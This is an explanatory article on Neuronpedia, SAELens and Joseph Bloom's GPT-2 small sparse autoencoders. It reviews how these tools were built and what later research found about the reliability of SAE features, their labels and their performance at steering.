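A short example script in SAEDashboard's documentation loads GPT-2 small and Bloom's layer 6 SAE, selects the first 256 features, runs a set of texts through both networks, and saves the dashboards as a web page. For the public site, the Neuronpedia team uses a separate program, the Neuronpedia runner, which does the same for every feature in an SAE and writes the results in the site's format.

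The runner processes features in batches, of 64 in the documented example, probably to limit memory use. Storing the activations of all 24,576 features on 3.1 million tokens would take 77 billion numbers, or about 309 gigabytes at four bytes each. A batch of 64 features needs less than one gigabyte, and 384 batches cover the whole SAE.

### What SAELens does

SAELens, the library that loads the SAE in that script, is Bloom's training code under a later name. To train an SAE, a user chooses a model, a place in the model and a collection of text, then sets the dictionary size and the L1 coefficient, and the library does the rest. In his notes for the first packaged version, *SAE Lens*, Bloom recommends the same learning rate and L1 coefficient for GPT-2 small as in his February release. He also explains that the texts are 128 tokens long because short texts take less compute, though longer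 ones seemed better in theory.

To load a trained SAE, a user gives two names. The release name, "gpt2-small-res-jb", identifies Bloom's set of SAEs, and "blocks.6.hook_resid_pre" identifies the SAE for the residual stream as it enters layer 6. Before spring 2024, users had to give the exact name of a file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

SAELens was originally called mats_sae_training, after the mentoring programme Bloom was in. Lin's personal copy still has that name, and GitHub lists it as a fork of SAELens, confirming that the two are the same project. The first release under the new name came out on April 6, 2024, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a page that tracks the package's versions. The repository's name probably changed at about that time.

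The change log at Safety CLI shows that Lin's contribution "Generate and upload Neuronpedia artifacts" went into the code shortly before David Chanin, another developer, set up the sae_lens package. An earlier entry reads "notebook for Johny", presumably Lin, so Lin and Bloom were already sharing code informally. Safety CLI's *Sae-lens* log records that in November 2024 developers added each SAE's Neuronpedia identifier to the settings that SAELens loads with it. A script could then find the matching dashboards automatically.

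In March 2024, adding an SAE to the site took more manual work. A researcher filled in a form, which was supposed to take less than five minutes, and Bloom and Lin then loaded the SAE into Bloom's code by hand. Bloom estimated a wait of one to two weeks, or possibly a few days if the SAE was similar to those already on the site. He planned to automate the process after the first few users.

Getting data out was easier. Users could add a little text to the address of any feature page and get its contents as JSON, a format that programs can read. This grew into what Neuronpedia now bills as the world's first interpretability API, a way for programs to use the site directly. It had no documentation yet, and Lin asked people not to call it 100,000 times in a loop, offering to send them the data instead. Downloading Bloom's whole set one feature at a time would have taken almost three times that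 many requests. By late 2026, users could run the site's tools from code or download its data in bulk, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

SAELens has also grown well beyond GPT-2 small. Version 6 came out in July 2025, and the current documentation explains how to use its SAEs with any model written in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names Chanin as the active developer and describes SAELens and Neuronpedia as the same organisation. Recent additions include several newer kinds of SAE and a way to train small ones on synthetic data, where the researcher knows in advance which features the SAE should find.

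## Who used the platform, and has the bet on sparse autoencoders held up?

Some researchers put their own SAEs on Neuronpedia, and others use its dashboards or explanations in their studies. Others only download Bloom's weights, so they use RES-JB but not the platform. A link or a citation isn't evidence that researchers did any of these things.

When *Announcing Neuronpedia* appeared in March 2024, the site hosted more than 600,000 dashboards. Just under half came from Bloom's SAEs. Others came from SAEs that Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski had trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers, a set the site calls ATT-KK. These features describe what attention contributes at one layer, not the whole residual stream. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page also lists sets from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Its releases for other models include sets from Google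 DeepMind, Alibaba and Fudan University. But a listing is weak evidence that a set's makers use the site, since Lin put up Bloom's first features without being asked.

### Sorting features by their logit weights

Bloom and Lin were early users of their own dashboards. In March 2024 they published *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, an informal study of the layer 8 SAE. They wanted to know how much they could learn about a feature from its logit weights alone.

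For most features, the weights form a rough bell curve with a few outliers, often related words. Bloom and Lin looked for other shapes using three statistics: the standard deviation (how spread out the weights are), the skewness (whether one tail is longer) and the kurtosis (how thick the tails are). They described four types:

| Type | Shape of the weights | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Very thick tails, small spread | Promotes a few specific tokens, such as a closing bracket |
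| Partition | Wide spread, often two peaks | Promotes about half of all tokens and suppresses the rest, according to initial spaces and capitals |
| Prediction | Long right tail | Promotes a class of tokens, such as numbers or one form of verb |
| Suppression | Long left tail | Suppresses a class of tokens |

They gave no exact thresholds and did not count the features of each type. They also doubted that a clear boundary exists between suppression and partition features.

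Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from biology to find out which class of tokens a feature promotes. Biologists often rank genes by how strongly a disease affects them, then check whether a known set of genes is concentrated at one end of the ranking. Bloom and Lin did the same with sets of tokens, ranking tokens by logit weight. The test moves down the ranking and keeps a running total, which rises at each token in the set and falls at every other token. A large swing means the set is concentrated near the top or the bottom.

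They ran this on the 5,000 most skewed features. Feature 5382, for verbs ending in "-ing", scored highest. A few tokens labelled as verbs did not fit, including "Viking" and "String", but the software had mislabelled them. Feature 89 had seemed from its dashboard to promote pairs of capital letters, but the test showed that it promotes capitalised tokens in general.

Feature 2896 was harder to interpret. It scored high on a set of 300 common boys' names and low on the matching set of girls' names, so it looked like a feature for predicting boys' names. But those names were not the tokens it promoted most, and it also promoted titles such as "Mr". The ten tokens it suppressed most were strongly female, though suppressed tokens rarely have a theme. After reading its top activating examples on Neuronpedia and testing variations of them, Bloom and Lin concluded that it often activates on punctuation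 after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". It probably helps the model keep writing about a man, which makes boys' names more likely, along with other words.

The test can only find sets that someone has thought to try, and Bloom and Lin did not calculate how often a given score would arise by chance.

### What other researchers did with RES-JB

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used both Bloom's weights and Neuronpedia's explanations. Bloom had suggested looking for redundant features in neighbouring layers. Balcells and colleagues ran all twelve SAEs on 10 million tokens and measured how closely each feature's activations matched those of every feature in the next layer, a total of more than six billion pairs.

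Some features continued from layer to layer almost unchanged. A feature for panic, for example, had a near-duplicate in every layer from 0 to 5. Others looked like logical combinations of earlier features. A layer 2 feature for Estonia activated almost only when two layer 1 features did, one for Baltic countries and one for Estonian names and places. But more than half of the features at each layer had no close match in the next, and in later layers the share rose to 80%. These links are correlations, but when the researchers switched features off, they found that the links were often, though not always, causal. They also found that the graph can help Neuronpedia catch wrong explanations. If two features almost always activate together but have unrelated explanations, at least one explanation is probably wrong.

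Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, needed only the weights. They asked whether some concepts take up two or more dimensions that cannot be separated. Days of the week arranged in a circle might qualify. Latitude and longitude would not, because they can vary independently, and neither would dog breeds, because only one applies at a time. To cover a circle with only two features, an SAE would need to keep both active all the time. The L1 penalty discourages that, so the SAE should instead learn many features pointing in similar directions.

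The team therefore sorted the features of Bloom's layer 7 SAE into 1,000 clusters by direction, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and inspected about 500 of the results. They found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. GPT-2 doesn't seem able to calculate with these circles. It got 8 of 49 questions right when asked things like which day is two days after Monday, while random guessing among the seven days would average 7. The evidence that a model uses such circles comes from two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

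Later work suggests that the circles may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested weekdays in three models, all larger than GPT-2 small. Adding a time of day moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant words such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time of day did. They concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Engels and colleagues had already noticed the gaps, and their definition doesn't require a continuous circle. Either way, a researcher who reads Bloom's weekday features one dashboard at a time will miss the circular arrangement.

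In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke reports a related pattern from a project with Bloom, in which features in GPT-2 small activate in clusters, including one that tracks the position within a web address. Most features can still be understood on their own, and the clusters become smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. At least some of this work used a later set of SAEs that Bloom trained on layer 8, not the original twelve.

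The worst result for RES-JB comes from Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tested whether features separate two facts about a city: its country and its continent. If "country" features are really separate, replacing Toronto's with Tokyo's should make the model place Toronto in Japan while still placing it in North America. A training procedure chose the best features for the swap, and the score is the average accuracy on the two questions. These are the scores for changing the country:

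| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual entries of the residual stream | 71 | 73 |
| Features from Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Features from OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Directions trained for this task | 94 | 94 |

An unmodified model would score at least 50, because it would still get the continent right. Bloom's SAE did worse than that at layer 1. Much of the damage may come from poor reconstruction, since passing the activations through the SAE without any swap left only 56% of the model's answers correct. The test covered just 40 cities, and OpenAI's SAE, which uses a newer design, at least matched the residual stream entries at layer 1. Still, none of the SAEs clearly improved on the raw entries they were supposed to untangle, even though the last row shows that much higher scores were possible.

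Bloom's SAEs also make unusually harmful errors. Replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream with their reconstruction changes the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives further evidence that SAE errors are systematic: a simple linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activations, and larger SAEs mostly make large errors on the same passages as smaller ones.

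### A misleading label

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used Neuronpedia's explanations to investigate why GPT-2 small makes mistakes. They gave it 300 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". It failed on 61. The feature in Bloom's layer 8 SAE most strongly associated with failure was feature 17,491, which Neuronpedia's explanations connect with cryptographic keys. This feature was active in the 45 sentences where someone gives away "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of them. An obvious explanation is that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys.

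Further tests didn't support this explanation. Removing the feature should have raised accuracy on those sentences, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the researchers generated five different sets of sentences, the ones about keys failed at least 75% of the time in every set, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one. A simple classifier predicted failures equally well from the raw residual stream and from the 100 best features. The removal test covered only one feature at one layer, so a group of features could still be responsible.

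The label is doubtful too. The feature promotes "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding", which Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate with cryptography. But these words also follow "key" in "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "key binding", so the feature may simply respond to the word "key".

### "What if SAEs suck?"

Lin and Bloom asked this question themselves in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. They were cautiously optimistic, and wrote that if SAEs were a mistake, the site should help people find out quickly by comparing SAEs with other methods and trying to break them.

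A commenter suggested that SAEs might fail by revealing the structure of the text rather than of the network. If two things usually appear together in writing, an SAE could give them one feature even though the model handles them separately. Bloom replied that Anthropic had trained an SAE on a model with random weights and got noticeably different features, many of them for single tokens. He also pointed out that learning the structure of its data helps a model, so finding that structure in an SAE doesn't show that the model ignores it. He thought the worry about merged features was reasonable, and said he wasn't sure how to tell the cases apart.

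In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. A language model then explained a sample of features, and the researchers scored each explanation by whether it helped a language model recognise correctly marked examples. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Anthropic's result from a one-layer model.

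This casts more doubt on the scores than on the features. A random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, so a feature for a single word can describe them correctly. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, features in later layers activate on a wider variety of tokens, as features for abstract concepts should, while in random models they stay tied to one or a few. A high score, like the 96 that Lin's Star Wars explanation received, is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything interesting, though Heap and colleagues did not test GPT-2.

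Later work also bears on Bloom's idea of comparing several SAEs trained on the same model. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the features from different runs are barely more alike than random ones. More training may make the features more alike, but a good reconstruction score would not show that it was needed.

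Dense features, which Bloom had treated as a fault to avoid in training, seem to reflect something in the model, even if people can't yet interpret it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested this by removing the directions they occupy from the activations, then training a new SAE. If training caused dense features, they should have come back, but almost none did.

### Are SAEs better than the alternatives?

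The results are less favourable when researchers try to control a model. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers involve a chosen concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. With a different procedure for choosing and labelling features, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. This is plausible, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that explanations based on activating examples often fail to describe a feature's effect on the output. But the new procedure is supervised, so someone has to specify what to look for. That loses some of the appeal of SAEs, which was that they could find concepts nobody had specified.

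SAEs have also fared worse than another method in a comparison since *AxBench*. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* describes a method that looks for groups of neurons that activate together. Like SAEs, it needs no supervision, and its features outperformed theirs at steering in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Single neurons may have been the wrong unit for Neuronpedia's game, but combinations of them could still be a useful one.

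Lin and Bloom helped build one of the larger tests of SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. Better results on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, scored slightly worse on those measures but separated concepts much better, and their advantage grew with size. This gives some support to the view that the early SAEs were just poor examples of a good method. Most of the team had worked on SAEs or tools for them, which makes the negative finding more credible.

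A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, as well as from the whole. This encourages it to keep general features, which ordinary SAEs tend to lose. In an ordinary SAE, a feature for words starting with "z" may fail to activate on "zebra" because a zebra feature activates instead. This problem is called feature absorption. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) tested one feature of a Matryoshka SAE on 427 words starting with "z", and it activated on all of them. He cautioned that this result did not mean anyone had solved absorption, and he described no test on words starting with other letters.

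### How the site responded

Neuronpedia added methods that rival sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It hosts the *SAEBench* results and the "concepts" from *AxBench*, which users can search instead of SAE features.

On March 31, 2025, Lin made the site's code open source, after pausing most new development for two months to prepare. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and data. Lin said each collaboration with researchers had required his team's engineering time, and he wanted researchers to be able to add the technical parts themselves. He also released more than 4 terabytes of data, which by his count covered 11 models, over 60 million features and similar objects, and over 50 million explanations. The software was still hard to set up, and three weeks later Lin called the process "crap".

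The site now covers nearly 40 models and describes itself as a general interpretability platform. Its newer tools include Circuit Tracer, which maps the steps leading to a model's answer, Natural Language Autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and Assistant Axis, which monitors and stabilises a chatbot's character. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters, and Anthropic researchers worked on several of these tools.

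Neuronpedia is still adding SAEs, including recent ones for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and Bloom's twelve are still online. In November 2026, the page for GPT-2 small also gained a new set of dashboards for the model's neurons.
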